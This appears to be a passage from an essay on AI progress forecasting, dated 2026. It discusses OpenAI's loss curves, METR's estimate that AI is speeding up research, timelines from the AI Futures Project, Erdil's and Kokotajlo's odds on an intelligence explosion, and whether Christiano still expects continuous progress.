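The bend does not mean that a scaling law failed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same graph with computing power on the horizontal axis instead of the date. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Then it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and scaled up quickly. If so, the loss might have followed a predictable path when plotted against computing power, but barely changed and then dropped sharply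 when plotted against the date. This is an outsider's reconstruction, though gw considers it the leading explanation.

The capability indexes did not bend at the same time as the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR researchers put forward on December 5 to explain this. Models may differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem, which would affect their task performance but not their loss.

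An earlier pair of OpenAI models shows the opposite mismatch. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress between the two models and might then have overestimated progress in 2026.

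Pachocki had proposed using loss to set common limits on AI development. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds.

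Lorica notes that Anthropic also raised the problem that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models. Scaling laws do not predict such improvements because each law applies to a fixed training method. These improvements are also the part of progress most likely to be affected by a change in who does the research.

Suppose that computing power grows threefold a year and better algorithms make each operation six times as useful. Together they produce an 18-fold improvement. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the factor of six would become 36 and the total would be 108. On a logarithmic scale, overall progress would be

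ln 108/ln 18 ≈ 1.6

times as fast. If computing power had supplied the factor of six and algorithms the factor of three, the same change would make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

### Opposite forecasts from the same curves

METR's estimate persuaded some forecasters that an intelligence explosion was close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) work at the AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they write that they now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

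They started from METR's doubling and its guess that AI was responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration, and calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation, 2^0.8 = 1.74, gives much the same answer. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4.

Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends. A straight line through recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, reaches their threshold in the second half of 2027. An exponential curve through employees' estimates of how much AI helps them reaches it in mid-2028. Their more detailed model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up.

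Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of that model had assigned a probability of under 4 percent to a speed-up this large by November 2026. The forecasters acknowledge the error and offer several possible reasons for it without settling on one. The methods also provide less independent support than one would expect from their number, because several rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. A mistake in either would affect many of the results.

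Others have seen the same evidence and expect slower progress. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher formerly at Epoch AI, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still expects rapid progress, including AI that can beat any video game on a major online store by the end of 2027.

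Both men thought the gap between their probabilities was fairly small. Erdil puts the odds of an explosion at one to four and Kokotajlo puts them at better than one to one, so evidence that favoured an explosion by four to one would bring Erdil to about even odds. The existing curves do not provide that evidence, because they barely distinguish progress that continues at its new pace from progress that keeps accelerating.

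Suppose AI is now advancing at twice its old rate. If that rate stays constant, the next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the next three years will bring six. If the rate instead doubles every year, the totals will be about 2.9 and about 20. The first-year difference is smaller than METR's uncertainty about the present rate, so a forecaster has to choose between the two assumptions largely on other grounds, such as how much research AI can take over and whether a shortage of computing power will slow progress.

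### Whether Christiano still expects continuity

Christiano now also takes very rapid progress seriously. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues as it is now. He means systems so much better than people at almost everything that humans would have little chance of controlling them. Patel describes them in his introduction as powerful enough to overthrow the government.

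In the interview, Christiano sees "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". This remark is about how people will cope with the change, not about AI skipping intermediate levels of ability, so it isn't a retreat from gradualism. He has just said that developers will probably need to slow the process down, and he is worried that they won't be able to do so safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise takes the remark to mean that such a fast transition would be rough even if it went well.

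Christiano describes a continuous mechanism in which AI is automating more and more of its own development, rapidly increasing the amount and quality of the work that goes into it. This fits his 2021 expectation that AI would first double the speed of research, and that each later doubling in efficiency would come sooner than the last. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took half as long as the previous one, the whole series would fit into a year. Progress would still pass through every level, though it might pass through the last few in days. Mowshowitz comments that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

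Christiano therefore appears to have changed his mind about the date while still expecting continuous progress. But the new date is a problem for his 2018 test, which requires world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. World output is growing far too slowly to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2027. If superintelligence arrived by then and output doubled during the following year, the test would not be met, even if every ability had risen continuously. Weaker systems would have come first, as he predicted, but would have had too little time to transform the economy.
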